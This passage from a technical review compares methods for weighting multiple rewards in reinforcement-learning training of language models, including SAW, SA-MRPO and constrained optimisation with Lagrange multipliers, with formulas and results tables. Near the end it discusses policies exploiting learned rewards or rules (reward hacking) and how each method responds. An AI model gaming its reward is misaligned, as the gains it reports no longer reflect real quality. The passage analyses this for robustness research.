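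He and colleagues argue that GDPO makes this worse, because it magnifies small differences. Their argument applies less to pass/fail rewards. With a 99% pass rate, such a reward varies within only about 8% of groups of eight, so its influence shrinks even under GDPO.

### Weights that follow the spread

Despite its full name, stage-aware dynamic weighting, SAW doesn't divide training into stages. At each step, it computes the coefficient of variation of each reward, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, and uses each reward's share of the total as its weight:

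$$\mathrm{CV}_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k + \delta}, \qquad \omega_k = \frac{\mathrm{CV}_k}{\sum_l \mathrm{CV}_l}$$

Here $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of reward $k$ over the whole batch, and $\delta$ is a tiny constant. SAW applies the weights to the raw rewards with GRPO and to the separately normalised advantages with GDPO. With GDPO, it also multiplies by the number of rewards to keep the overall size the same.

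Suppose four responses score 0.94, 1, 0.97 and 0.97 on a reward the model has nearly mastered, and 0.04, 0, 0 and 0 on one it has just begun to earn. With equal weights, GRPO gives the first response an advantage of 0 and the second +1.63, so the only response that earned any of the new reward gets no reinforcement. The coefficients of variation of the two rewards are 0.02 and 1.73, so SAW gives the new reward 99% of the weight, and the first response's advantage becomes +1.73.

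Multiplying a reward by ten leaves its coefficient of variation unchanged. He and colleagues consider this a strength, but when SAW weights raw rewards, the enlarged reward still contributes ten times as much to the sum. Only the version of SAW that uses GDPO removes differences in scale.

Adding a constant to a reward changes its coefficient of variation, which is a problem for learned rewards because their zero point is arbitrary. If a rule has a 90% pass rate and the learned scores have a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 2, SAW gives the rule a weight of 0.54. Adding 10 to every learned score raises the rule's weight to 0.74, even though the responses are no better or worse. He and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They suggest subtracting the lowest score in the batch from every score, but the weights would then depend heavily on a single bad response.

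They tested SAW on two tasks. For tool calling, they trained two Qwen2.5 models on the same kind of data and rule-based rewards that Liu and colleagues used for GDPO. For summarisation, they trained the smaller model on 2,560 Reddit posts, and a Gemini model scored each summary from 0 to 10 for quality and for conciseness. The gradient-based baseline comes from *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* and gives more weight to rewards whose gradients agree with the overall update.

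| Method | Tool calling, 1.5B | Tool calling, 3B | Summaries, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.25% | 34.57% | 14.69 |
| GRPO, equal weights | 32.55% | 36.27% | 18.20 |
| GRPO, gradient-based weights | 33.41% | 35.60% | 18.76 |
| GRPO, SAW | 33.53% | 36.35% | 18.80 |
| GDPO, equal weights | 33.82% | 35.58% | 18.80 |
| GDPO, gradient-based weights | 33.93% | 36.43% | 18.94 |
| GDPO, SAW | 34.02% | 36.62% | 19.07 |

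SAW beat equal weights in every comparison, but its gains in tool calling range from 0.1 to 1.0 points. He and colleagues repeated each evaluation four times but report no repeated training runs, so the smaller gains could be due to chance. The training curves are better evidence for their explanation, because the format reward reached its plateau sooner with SAW. SAW added less than 3% to the time per step, while the gradient-based method added 159% to 189%.

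The summarisation test used learned rewards, but the same judge supplied both the training rewards and the test scores. Some of the gain could therefore come from learning what that judge scores highly rather than from writing better summaries. Neither task combined a rule-based reward with a learned one.

### Weights that follow the room for improvement

A low coefficient of variation means that responses score alike, not that they score well. If every response gets the same mediocre score, SAW gives that reward no weight. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, measure instead how close the average reward is to its maximum. For each reward, they compute a saturation ratio $s_k$ over the batch and use it to shrink the nominal weight $w_k$:

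$$s_k = \frac{\bar r_k - r_k^{\min}}{r_k^{\max} - r_k^{\min}}, \qquad \tilde w_k = w_k\,(1 - s_k)^{\gamma}$$

The method, SA-MRPO, applies these weights to separately normalised rewards and then normalises over the batch, as GDPO does. The exponent $\gamma$ controls how strongly it favours rewards that are further from their maximum, and $\gamma = 0$ gives GDPO. If the average correctness reward is 0.4 and the average length reward is 0.95, correctness gets 1.9 times the weight of length at $\gamma = 0.25$ and 12 times at $\gamma = 1$.

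This can change whether training reinforces or discourages a response. Suppose a short, wrong answer has a normalised advantage of +1.5 for length and −1 for correctness. With equal nominal weights, GDPO reinforces it. Wang and colleagues derive the exponent at which the combined advantage changes sign, here $\ln 1.5 / \ln 12$, or about 0.16. With any higher exponent, training makes the wrong answer less likely.

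For a pass/fail reward, both methods use a measure that depends only on the pass rate $p$. SAW uses the coefficient of variation, $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, and the other method uses a saturation factor, $(1-p)^\gamma$.

| Pass rate | SAW's coefficient of variation | Saturation factor, $\gamma = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.00 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 99% | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Both reduce the influence of a rule that the model has mastered. SAW also greatly increases the influence of a rule that the model rarely passes, which is risky because passes are most likely to be false positives when they are rare.

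Wang and colleagues used only rule-based rewards. Their most careful comparison trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on maths problems with a correctness reward and a length reward that fell from 1 at 1,024 tokens to 0 at 2,048. The first two columns show average rewards on maths problems from the evaluation set, over three training runs. The last two cover four standard benchmarks, with two or three runs per method. DVAO is another adaptive method, based on the variance of the rewards.

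| Method | Correctness reward | Length reward | Benchmark accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.327 | 0.419 | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GDPO | 0.448 | 0.997 | 42.6% | 487 |
| DVAO | 0.452 | 0.996 | 40.0% | 508 |
| SAW | 0.510 | 0.927 | 47.4% | 855 |
| SA-MRPO, $\gamma = 0.75$ | 0.533 | 0.923 | 49.9% | 856 |

SA-MRPO's lead over SAW is only about 1.4 standard errors on the benchmarks, but about four standard errors in correctness reward. Both methods traded some of the length reward for more correct answers. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.25 to 1 increased correctness further, from 0.476 to 0.540, and reduced the length reward from 0.986 to 0.899.

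In further maths tests with Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, SA-MRPO was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, where the larger model scored 16.5% with SA-MRPO and 11.5% with GDPO. SA-MRPO produced more overlong responses in 10 of the 15 comparisons, though never more than 1.7%. The code experiments rewarded passing tests and running without errors. There, SA-MRPO raised the share of tests passed by 0.6 to 2.3 points on three benchmarks and lowered it on a fourth. Each setting in the maths and code experiments had one training run.

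The best value of the exponent $\gamma$ varied. For the 3-billion-parameter model, average accuracy rose from 26.4% at $\gamma = 0$ to a peak of 28.0% at $\gamma = 0.5$, then fell to 27.6% at $\gamma = 1$, so most of the benefit came from using a positive exponent at all.

### Does the change in weight matter, or only its average?

Neither of these papers reports a run with a tuned fixed weight. SA-MRPO gave the length reward a low weight because that reward was close to its maximum in the trained models. At the final rewards in the table, the formula gives length about 0.26 times the weight of correctness, so GDPO with a fixed length weight of 0.26 might have done as well.

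In Liu and colleagues' sweep, lowering the fixed weight on length was enough to raise GDPO's AIME accuracy slightly, although they used a different length limit. To show that timing matters, researchers would need to record the average weight an adaptive method uses, then train again with the weight fixed at that average.

### Setting a required pass rate

A developer may care less about the weight itself than about the result, for example that 90% of slogans stay within the word limit. Constrained optimisation starts from that requirement. It maximises the average learned reward subject to a pass rate of at least $\tau$, using a *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda$ as an adjustable weight on the rule:

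$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_{\text{learned}}] + \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_{\text{rule}}] - \tau\big)$$

For a given $\lambda$, the policy maximises $r_{\text{learned}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{rule}}$, so a pass is worth $\lambda$ points of learned reward. After measuring the pass rate $\hat p$, training updates the multiplier with step size $\eta$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\tau - \hat p)\big)$$

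With a target pass rate of 0.90, an observed pass rate of 0.70 and a step size of 0.5, the multiplier rises by 0.5 × (0.90 − 0.70) = 0.10, for example from 1 to 1.1. If the pass rate then reaches 0.94, the next update lowers the multiplier by 0.02.

*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) uses the same rule to control how often an agent overspends its budget, and works out where the multiplier can settle. If it settles at a positive value below its cap, the agent overspends at exactly the permitted rate. If it settles at zero, the agent overspends at or below that rate, and the constraint has no effect on training.

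### From reward ceilings to required pass rates

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) applied constrained optimisation to a language model trained on several rewards at once. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward was METEOR, a fixed formula that compares the wording of a reply with that of a reference. The other came from a trained classifier that checked whether the reply had the same intent as the reference, such as asking a question. The training therefore combined a rule-based reward with a learned one, though neither was a pass/fail check.

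Their main concern was over-optimisation. When they trained on either reward alone, the average of several other text-quality measures rose and then fell. They used the turning points as targets and required both rewards to hit them while keeping the policy as close as possible to the starting model. In this version, a multiplier can become negative, which pushes an excessive reward back down.

Over five training runs, this method and a version that treated the targets as minimums both scored higher than PPO with fixed weights. The baseline was strong because Moskovitz and colleagues took the fixed weights from the best of ten earlier runs, the same number they used to find the targets. The constrained method also held up better when they trained three times as long. A third version, which maximised the weighted sum and treated the targets as ceilings, did less well, which they attribute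 to unstable optimisation.

Setting the targets 10% lower sped up early progress but led to a lower plateau, and setting them 10% higher pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful. Estimating the targets from both rewards together worked better than estimating them separately. Moskovitz and colleagues also found targets within a single run by testing the model at intervals, but this method still needs a reliable measure of quality.

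*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) tested required pass rates with GRPO. It trained three Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K maths problems to give short responses, while requiring minimum rates of correct answers, correct format and whole-number answers. The table shows the share of correct answers on the test set, with the average length in tokens in brackets.

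| Model | Required in training | GDPO | Multipliers, summed rewards | Multipliers, separate normalisation | PPO with multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 75% | 62.9% (297) | 64.0% (247) | 71.2% (293) | 60.4% (347) |
| 3B | 90% | 77.0% (330) | 75.1% (335) | 80.2% (350) | 64.2% (753) |
| 7B | 95% | 76.8% (127) | 73.1% (120) | 88.7% (257) | 89.1% (328) |

With separate normalisation, the constrained method gave more correct answers than GDPO at every size. It met all its requirements on the training problems but missed the correctness requirement by 4 to 10 points on the test problems, so meeting a required rate in training does not guarantee meeting it on new prompts. All the rewards were rule-based, and the GDPO baseline's weights were again not tuned.

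A comparison on simulated driving included fixed weights and a gate that set the whole reward to zero after any safety violation. In ordinary scenes, the constrained run got 0.77 on a safety-weighted driving score from 0 to 1, compared with 0.65 for the starting model, 0.61 for the gated run, and 0.45 to 0.62 for four runs with fixed weights. Girgis and colleagues explain that the gate gives the model no credit for reducing violations until it has removed all of them.

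### How normalisation distorts a multiplier

Girgis and colleagues attribute the weak results for summed rewards to the gap between nominal and effective weights. A multiplier sets only the nominal weight. In the driving test, the multiplier for staying on the road came close to its maximum of 1, yet compliance stayed below the required 99%. In a small grid world, by contrast, tiny multipliers cut violations almost to zero, below the 1% the constraints allowed, and the agent reached its goal less reliably.

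In a saturated group, a multiplier cancels like any other weight, so raising it has no effect on groups in which every response fails. Girgis and colleagues avoid this by normalising each reward separately and making the weights add up to 1, so a higher multiplier reduces the learned reward's influence even in these groups. *AP-GRPO* (2026), on reconstructing impaired speech, also normalises the reward and the constraint separately. The work on budget-aware agents omits the division by the standard deviation.

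### What the developer still has to choose

Each method replaces one choice with others.

| Method | What changes the weights | What the developer sets | Rewards in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAW | Spread relative to the mean | Zero point of each reward, any priority weights | Two rules, or two judge scores |
| SA-MRPO | Distance from the maximum | Minimum and maximum rewards, nominal weights, $\gamma$ | Rules only |
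| Constraint with a multiplier | Distance from a target | Targets, step size, starting value, any cap | A graded rule and a classifier, or rules only |

A required pass rate of 90% is easier to choose than a weight of 0.3 because its meaning is plain. A target for a learned score lacks this advantage. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) limits a learned measure of harm, and a looser limit made the model more helpful but less harmless. The paper uses a limit of 1.495 because it gave a good balance, and choosing a limit this way is much like tuning a weight.

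SA-MRPO has a similar difficulty with learned rewards because a reward model's raw scores have no natural maximum. If scores average 8, the room for improvement is 20% of the range with a stated maximum of 10, but 80% with a stated maximum of 40.

None of these experiments maximises a learned reward subject to a required pass rate on a rule. Moskovitz and colleagues' conversations come closest.

### Moving objectives and oscillating multipliers

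Changing the weights makes training harder to interpret. The total reward can rise because the model improved or because the weights shifted towards the reward the model already earns. The weights can also change because one batch happened to contain harder prompts.

Weights that change during training can still serve a fixed goal. If one ignores SA-MRPO's normalisation steps and scales rewards from 0 to 1, its weights are those of gradient descent on the fixed quantity $\sum_k w_k (1-\bar r_k)^{\gamma+1}/(\gamma+1)$. At $\gamma = 1$, this means minimising the weighted sum of squared shortfalls. In the earlier choice between a dull slogan that passes and a charming one that fails, equal nominal weights would lead the model to choose the dull slogan 62% of the time. The method still doesn't guarantee that the model will keep what it has learned. Wang and colleagues show that when two rewards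 conflict, an update can lower the one whose weight has been reduced.

A multiplier $\lambda$ has a fixed target but may never settle. In the same slogan example without a KL penalty, the best policy always passes when $\lambda$ is above 0.7 and always fails when it is below. With a target pass rate of 90% and a step size of 0.5, each failing step raises $\lambda$ by 0.45 and each passing step lowers it by 0.05. If the policy adapts fully between updates, it passes on nine steps out of ten. The average pass rate matches the target, but the final model either always passes or always fails. A KL penalty with $\beta = 0.05$ lets $\lambda$ settle at 0.81. With $\beta = 0.01$, the same step size is too large and $\lambda$ keeps oscillating.

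Moskovitz and colleagues point out that the usual convergence guarantees apply to averages over training, not to the final policy. They kept the multipliers within fixed bounds and used little momentum, because momentum kept a weight high for too long after the model met its target. In the harm-limiting experiment, the multiplier rose while the cost was above the limit and then fell, as intended, but this stage of training lasted only 20 steps.

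Some targets are also impossible to meet. The better rule in Tao and colleagues' comparison accepted only 68% of correct answers. On such problems, a model that was always right would miss a 90% target, and a step size of 0.5 would raise the multiplier by 0.11 at every update. As the multiplier grew, the rule-based reward would eventually overwhelm the learned reward and push the model towards whatever notation the rule accepts. Girgis and colleagues warn that one impossible constraint can stop progress on the others, and set lower correctness targets for smaller models.

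### When the measured reward is wrong

All these methods adjust the weights using the measured reward, so a false measurement also changes the weights. Suppose the learned scores have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and half of all responses pass the rule. SAW gives the learned reward a weight of 0.17. If the policy then begins to exploit the learned reward, so that one response in eight scores 30, the standard deviation rises sharply and SAW increases that reward's weight to about 0.50.

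SA-MRPO would instead lower the exploited reward's weight if the trick brought the average score close to the stated maximum. That could limit the damage, but the formula would respond as if the task were finished, even though quality had fallen. A multiplier has a similar flaw when the policy exploits the rule, because it falls once the measured pass rate reaches its target, even if the passes are false.

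Wang and colleagues tested a milder fault by setting the length reward to zero for a fixed share of responses, whatever their length. Without this corruption, training a 3-billion-parameter model raised correctness by about 10 to 12 points. With 10% of the length rewards corrupted, all the methods kept nearly all of that gain. With 30% corrupted, correctness fell by 2.1 points under SA-MRPO with $\gamma = 0.75$, 2.3 under SAW, 5.9 under GDPO and 10.2 under DVAO. Each of these four figures comes from one training run.

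The adaptive formulas did treat the false zeros as real failures. With 30% of its rewards set to zero, the length reward can appear at most 70% complete, so SA-MRPO keeps the length reward at 41% or more of its nominal weight even if every response is short enough. Random zeros are also easier to withstand than reward hacking, because a policy gains little by learning to produce them.
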